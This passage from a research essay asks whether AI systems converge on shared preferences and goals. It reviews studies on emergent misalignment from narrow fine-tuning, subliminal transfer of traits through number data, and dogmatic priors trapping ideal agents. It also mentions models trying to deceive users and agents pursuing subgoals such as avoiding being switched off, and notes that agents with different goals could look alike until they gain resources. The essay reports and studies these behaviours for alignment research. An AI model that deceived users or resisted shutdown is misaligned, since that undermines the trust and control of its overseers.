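Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and how democratic they are, and tested whether each pair of settings produced different rankings. The rankings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the set, differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, and those of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, in 15. More coherent preferences in one setting therefore don't guarantee more stable preferences across settings. However, the models shared some shifts. Relative to its own average,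 every model leaned towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when it had no task.

### Shared data and shared preference training

Similar preferences could come from the text that models learn from or from the training that turns them into assistants. Mazeika and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their experiments can't distinguish between the two because most used chat models, which developers had already trained to give helpful and harmless answers. A stronger test would compare models before and after that training, or models whose developers rewarded different behaviour.

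Some of the agreement seems to come from assistant training. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose which of two questions to answer, then answer it. The models preferred questions that allowed a very helpful answer and avoided those where an answer might cause harm. Both effects were large and similar across models, and both match what developers commonly reward.

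Wang and colleagues call other preferences emergent because training objectives don't easily explain them. Given a choice of professional tasks, the models in their study tended to favour technical work over real estate. They also liked questions that invited the kind of text they write when told to write anything they want. Shared training text could still explain these preferences, and the models that produced the free writing may be choosing whatever they are most used to producing.

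*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured which way models lean on pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs of models leaned the same way on average, and agreement was stronger within a single developer's family of models, such as Gemma or Qwen. We would expect this if similar training produces similar preferences, although models in one family usually also share pretraining data.

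On this evidence, shared training explains models' similar preferences better than convergence on a correct set of values does. Developers use similar pretraining data and similar assistant training, and the measurements can be explained without assuming that a correct set of values exists. The relative influence of pretraining data and assistant training is unknown.

### From choices to conduct

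A system's goals are the outcomes its choices tend to bring about, so its ranking of hypothetical outcomes is only indirect evidence of them. People's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for the same difference in language models by comparing the principles they state with the patterns in their decisions. Those decisions are responses to scenarios described in prompts, so they are also indirect evidence.

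Wang and colleagues went further by making the models do the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. Agreement across models depended on the kind of choice. For ten categories of question, the median rank correlation between two models was 0.79. For professional tasks from nine sectors, it was around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Rankings of nine or ten items are noisy, and correlations between unrelated rankings of nine items typically vary by about 0.35 around zero. But so many pairs had positive correlations that the agreement is unlikely to be chance.

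On the professional tasks, both weak and strong models agreed more with models of similar strength. Simple convergence would instead predict that strong models agree with one another while weak ones differ. The pattern fits better with preferences that change as models improve, so that models of the same generation share them.

Wang and colleagues also gave models free time with a command line and web access, and found that their behaviour differed from model to model. They cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models agreed almost perfectly on the values they stated but often behaved in ways that departed from those values.

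Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect how well models work. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as entries in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the prompts.

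| Difference between the two prompts | Entries favoured | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| With or without a strong appeal for effort | With appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% |

The models could therefore do better work when the prompt gave them a reason to, but the outcomes they said they preferred did not lead them to do so. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect must be small.

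This result is fairly weak evidence. In three of the four areas, both outcomes saved lives, so even the low-ranked one was worth writing well for. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fiction. But harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models responded to at least some consequences described in the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so an aversion that comes from training can affect behavior.

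Games show a similar gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated each model's preferences from its answers and used them to predict its choices in the last round of several games, where there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the model earned for itself. The size of the error for the partner's earnings and for the environment varied by model and game.

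Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Convergence in fitted utilities is therefore some evidence that models converge in what they say and refuse, but little evidence that they converge in what they would pursue as agents.

### One network with several sets of preferences

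A sentence in the prompt is often enough to give one pretrained model different preferences, which should be hard if learning about the world determined what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities over 6,000 tasks for one model's default assistant and six personas. The utilities of the "evil" persona were negatively correlated with those of several of the others.

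Prompting a model to play a role shows what it can imitate, whereas fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes its weights. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of safety training, in which a model only becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

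The change to the weights can be tiny. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W*₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r* is the rank, the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* sets the strength of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192, or about 0.05% as many. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment.

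Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned versions of a model share a direction in their internal vectors that is associated with misaligned behaviour. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the behaviour by moving the vectors along such a direction. One explanation is that pretraining leaves the model with a representation of a misaligned character, which fine-tuning makes more active. Another is that the model infers an intention from the training examples and applies it elsewhere. A third is that properties of the training process are responsible.

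Some evidence suggests that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how well aligned models' answers to individual test questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only the models' internal vectors for those questions from before it. They also found a moderate to high similarity between how fine-tuning moved the vectors for training prompts and for test questions. On this view, the shared direction reported by Soligo and colleagues is not convergence between independent networks, because all the versions started from the same weights.

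Papers disagree about how reliably emergent misalignment appears. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the narrow task. The papers may disagree partly because the 2 of 12 counts only models in which the effect appeared consistently. Early stopping may also hide the problem instead of removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an appendix to a 12-model replication, in which early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

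*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a controlled comparison from 2026 in which Tice and colleagues pretrained models under four data conditions. After narrow fine-tuning, all four showed emergent misalignment, including the one that had been least misaligned beforehand.

### A trait that passes through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, passes a preference from one model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. The experiment has four steps:

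1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything but properly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on number sequences generated by a teacher model that had been given a favorite animal. When asked for its own favorite, the student often names the teacher's animal, but only if the two have the same base model. Independently trained models can share a great deal of knowledge and still not pass on the preference, so the transfer seems to depend on the details of a particular set of weights. If so, different models store such preferences differently, even if they agree on which inputs are similar.

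The effect is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 number sequences and counted how often their answers to 50 questions contained the animal's name. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate for "wolf" was 8.9% before training. It rose to 20.8% with an adapter of rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 22.0% at rank 256. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation, in training and testing. Without it, the rate at rank 32 was 12.9%.

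Nief and colleagues conclude from experiments on small open models that subliminal learning is an unstable side effect of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Whether or not LoRA causes the effect, the experiments show that a short training run can change a stated preference in a model that is otherwise doing an unrelated task.

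### How much fine-tuning changes a representation

Direct measurements suggest that fine-tuning leaves most of a network's representation intact. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models before and after fine-tuning, using CKA at every layer. In all models and tasks, the later layers changed most. *SliceFine* (2025) found that the amount of change depends on the task. After training on two tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, CKA with the original model stayed high even in the last layer. After training to judge the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, CKA fell as the adapter's rank grew, especially in the upper layers. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that the final-layer CKA between Llama-3-8B and its further-trained versions also varied with the kind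 of words the extra training data targeted.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found little difference between the average internal vectors of four robot-control models that had the same starting point but different sets of tasks. The cosine similarity between these averages was 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 and 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31, the last layer examined. Comparing averages can hide differences, because any large component shared by all inputs pushes the similarity towards 1.

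These studies trained models on ordinary tasks and did not try to change what they prefer. The closest test of changing preferences is an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they simulated a citizens' assembly of six people, with profiles drawn from United States census data, and trained the model to match the assembly's votes. The training also penalised any change in the model's hidden vectors on ordinary text. On questions held out from training, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Preferences can therefore change a good deal under pressure to keep the representation the same, although the agreement started high and the penalty did not force the vectors to stay exactly the same.

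The similarity scores would also miss the simplest way fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, which is to add the same vector to the representation of every input. CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap between the old and new models would stay at exactly 1 if computed with straight-line distance. But the next layer's input would change, and if the vector points along a direction that controls the model's behaviour, its answers will change too. Researchers steer models this way, and Zhang and colleagues found similar movements for training and test prompts, which suggests that narrow fine-tuning does something partly like it. A score near 1 between two versions of a model is therefore no evidence that they would make the same choices.

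## Why agreement about the world does not fix a goal

Fine-tuning can change which outcomes a current language model favours while leaving most of its representation intact. Far more capable systems might still end up with the same goals because they all understand the same world. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with idealised agents, for which they can prove which properties the agents must share and which can differ.

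### Competent agents must have a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. A world model in their sense is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof works from the agent's choices alone, however its developers built or trained it. It makes three assumptions:

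- **Environment:** There are finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the current state in full.
- **Goals:** A goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained in a sequence or joined by "or". The depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
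- **Competence:** For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would.

If *P* is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with probability 0.3 and an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best one, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.0068 at depth 10,001. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the error is at most about 0.02 at the greater depth. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At depth 101, the estimate from the first agent for an outcome with probability 0.0001 could be off by 15 times the true value.

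The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent has to press it ten times. With its first action, the agent commits to one of two goals: that the door opens at most *r* times, or that it opens more than *r* times. A competent agent commits to the more likely one. The chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so the agent switches from the second goal to the first when *r* reaches 3. A perfect agent would switch there only if the probability of the door opening on each press were between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 presses, that range would be about 0.001 wide. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on *δ*.

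Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. Randomising therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. For the result to cover a randomising agent, the agent has to succeed more than half as often as the best one, and its choices give a less accurate estimate of the environment.

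Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent trained only for goals about the next step can reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely each one is to lead to a given outcome.

### What the theorem leaves open

Two agents that meet the conditions in the same environment must have world models that differ by no more than the sum of the models' errors. This is a reason to expect convergence, similar to the multitask scaling hypothesis with goals in place of training tasks. But the agreement is only about predictions. The proof uses only the agents' choices, so it doesn't show that their internal representations arrange inputs in similar ways, or even that the agents use their models to plan.

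The agents can also disagree about causes. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can pursue its goals well without knowing which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result that an agent does need causal knowledge to adapt when the environment itself changes. Agents with narrow purposes have even less reason to agree, because a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

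The theorem takes an agent's goal as an input, so it cannot be used to predict which goal an agent will pursue. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Richens and colleagues start from a policy and its goals and recover the world model. The agent in their proof pursues whatever goal it is given, including opposite ones. It would use the same estimate of 0.3 whether it was told to make the door open at most three times or more than three times.

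### Observers who start out disagreeing

Agents can also come to agree by seeing the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictions of two observers with different initial beliefs converge as they watch the same stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the main condition, which is that the first observer must not rule out anything the second considers possible. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event then shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to the second observer. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both assign probability 1 to this convergence. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, informally describes the condition as the agents being "not too opinionated".

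Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. One observer thinks the 70% rate has a 10% chance of being right, and another thinks it has a 90% chance, so they put the chance of heads on the next flip at 34% and 66%. The coin then lands heads in 14 of 20 flips, a result about 880 times as likely at the 70% rate as at the 30% rate. They now put the chance of heads at 69.6% and 70.0%. A third observer who was certain of the 30% rate from the start would still say 30%, and no number of flips would change that.

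Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor has a similar property. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Which programs are short depends on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine), so predictors that use different languages can start with very different beliefs. Leike and Hutter explain why this matters little for prediction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). On any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate, the predictor makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the language changes that number by at most a constant.

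A language model in pretraining is like these observers because its predictions don't affect which text comes next. The theorems are about ideal reasoners, but they suggest why models trained on the same text would make similar predictions. But similar predictions don't guarantee similar representations, as the identifiability proofs showed.

### Agents who choose what they observe

An agent's actions partly determine its evidence, so two agents in the same world can see different things and never come to agree. Suppose two agents both want as much reward as possible. A safe action gives a reward of 0.2 per step. Another action, which neither has tried, either gives 1 per step or leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The first agent assigns the bad case a probability of 0.9, and the second assigns it 0.1.

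The first agent expects the untried action to give a reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 a step. This is less than the safe action's 0.2, so it always takes the safe action. The second agent expects 0.9 a step and tries the other action. If that action is the good one, the second agent finds out at once and gets a reward of 1 a step from then on. The first agent correctly predicts a reward of 0.2 at every step, so nothing it sees corrects its belief about the untried action. Any agent with *p* above 0.8 would also never try the other action.

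The first agent isn't being careless, because the bad case is permanent. If it could go back to the safe action after one bad step, a trial would lose it only 0.2, and an agent that cares enough about the future would accept that loss for a 10% chance of gaining 0.8 at every later step. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem doesn't apply, because the agents see different data. If the first agent could watch the second, it would correct its mistake.

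Leike and Hutter proved that a mistake like this can trap even AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI combines Solomonoff-style prediction with a rule of choosing whichever action has the highest expected future reward. For almost any fixed way of behaving, they showed how to choose initial beliefs that make AIXI follow it:

1. Pick a policy that a computer can carry out, and a small number *ε*.
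2. Imagine a punishing environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, and pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it.
3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and AIXI's ordinary beliefs a weight of *ε*/2.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of this mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift probability from one to the other. The punishing environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + *ε*). With *ε* = 0.1 that is 91%, so the agent expects an average reward of at most about 0.09 per step from departing from the policy, even if its ordinary beliefs predict the maximum reward of 1. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 per step from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

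If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. This can't happen to an agent that maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to collections of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture of beliefs.

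One objection is that these beliefs are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind them are unnatural, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The two-agent example shows that ordinary pessimism can be enough when a mistake could be permanent.

Forcing the agent to explore helps more. The average performance of an agent called BayesExp eventually approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever its initial beliefs. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be dangerous or to reduce its reward. Exploration can also lead the agent into a trap it can't escape, after which the best possible performance may be poor.

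These results are consistent with the world-model theorem, which assumes that the agent is already competent and that no state is a permanent trap. An agent with a badly wrong belief about an action would lose bets on that action's outcome, so it would fail the competence condition. Richens and colleagues also give a version that assumes only that the agent acts sensibly given its own beliefs, and their method then recovers those beliefs whether or not they are true.

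### Whether understanding brings better goals

Even two agents with identical, accurate world models can want different things. A simple planner chooses the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s')$$

An agent has a world model *P* and places a value *U* on each outcome. Suppose a door is closed, and the only way to open it is to press a button that works 30% of the time. An agent that wants the door open will press the button, and one that wants it closed will not. Both agents use the same *P*, and improving *P* doesn't change *U*.

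In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the orthogonality thesis: nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He allows for some exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to be unintelligent, which would not stay intelligent if it succeeded. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't predict what training will produce. It could still be true if every system that developers built had similar goals.

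Some moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover those facts and act on them. This argument assumes that moral facts exist, that the agent can learn them, and that learning them would change what it wants. The essay *Convergence of human and AI values* argues that if moral truths exist, rational agents that investigate ethics should reach the same answers but need not care about them. An agent could then know that an action is wrong in the same way that it knows the action is illegal, and do it anyway.

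Daily Philosophy's *The Algorithm of the Logos* argues that greater intelligence makes bad values harder to keep. It claims that the more a system knew about the biology, the history and the moral arguments against racism, the harder it would be to train it to be racist. This is plausible for values that depend on false beliefs, as racism often does, but less so for a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, which doesn't depend on any.

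### The Platonic hypothesis applied to values

Huh and colleagues claim that networks converge on a model of what happens in the world. Human text also records what people value, so an accurate model of that text should represent those values. Some writers go further and suggest that models will come to share them.

A character in the short story *Moral reality check* argues that the best way to predict human writing may be to treat it as a distorted copy of ideal reasoning and ideal ethics, in which case a good predictor would learn the ideal. This follows the allegory of the cave, with text as the shadow and ethics as the object that casts it. But a predictor also has to model the distortions, so it could produce both the ideal and the flawed versions, and prediction alone would not make it prefer the ideal.

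In *Dialogue*, an online exchange with Gabriel Alfour, the AI researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models went from merely imitating human values to learning a "natural abstraction" of goodness. He still thinks that strategic ability could develop without moral ability. But he now claims that the most efficient way to acquire it in practice involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, which also teaches a system what it means to be good.

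In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a discussion with Vals, davidad expects independent minds to agree on compassion, non-coercion and the relief of suffering, but not on "one man, one vote" or Buddhist rituals. He explains this with a speculative theory that minds across many universes choose which other minds to simulate, and so favour certain ways of living. His view that pretraining on human writing gives a language model a good enough starting point to improve its own values doesn't depend on this theory.

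He also gives AlphaZero as a clear counterexample. It learned board games by playing against itself, which shows that training from scratch can produce a capable optimiser with no morality. He thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to give a randomly initialised language model good values by rewarding it, without any human text. His argument therefore implies convergence only among systems that learn from human culture, a much weaker claim than convergence among all capable systems.

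Alfour denies that anyone, human or machine, has found such an abstraction. He argues that human moral intuitions and theories break down outside familiar situations, and that language models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. Davidad concedes that current models often try to deceive their users and don't reliably act on the concept he thinks they have learned. Much of his confidence came from long conversations with the models. He doesn't think question-and-answer tests can detect the concept, which makes his claim hard for others to check. Alfour worries that such conversations mostly reflect the user's ideas, and would discount them as evidence.

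It would still be useful for models to represent human values well. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that developers could build a fairly simple optimiser and direct it at the representation of human values inside a world model, though it describes this as far from a complete plan for safety. That step is needed because a model can represent human values without pursuing them. Someone who wanted to manipulate people could also use the same representation.

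Convergence could also occur only among models with similar designs and training. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares it to convergent evolution, in which sharks and dolphins came to look alike because they faced similar pressures. On this view, a change in design or training could undo the similarity between models' concepts. If goals converge for the same reason, developers who reward different behaviour should get systems with different goals.

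### Shared subgoals

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same means are useful for many ends. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips would both benefit from money, computing power and not being switched off. Both would also benefit from an accurate world model, so we should expect agents to agree about the world even if their final goals have nothing in common.

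The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't cover every goal. An agent that cares only about the next step has little use for resources, and one that wants to shut down quickly has no reason to avoid being switched off. Sharing a subgoal can also make agents competitors rather than allies, as when two agents need the same supply of electricity.

Shared subgoals make final goals harder to infer from behaviour. While two agents with different final goals are both earning money and buying computers, an observer may see no difference between them. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine an agent's goal only from its optimal behaviour in several environments. The two agents could therefore make the same predictions and choices in every situation tested, and differ only once they had enough resources to pursue their final goals.
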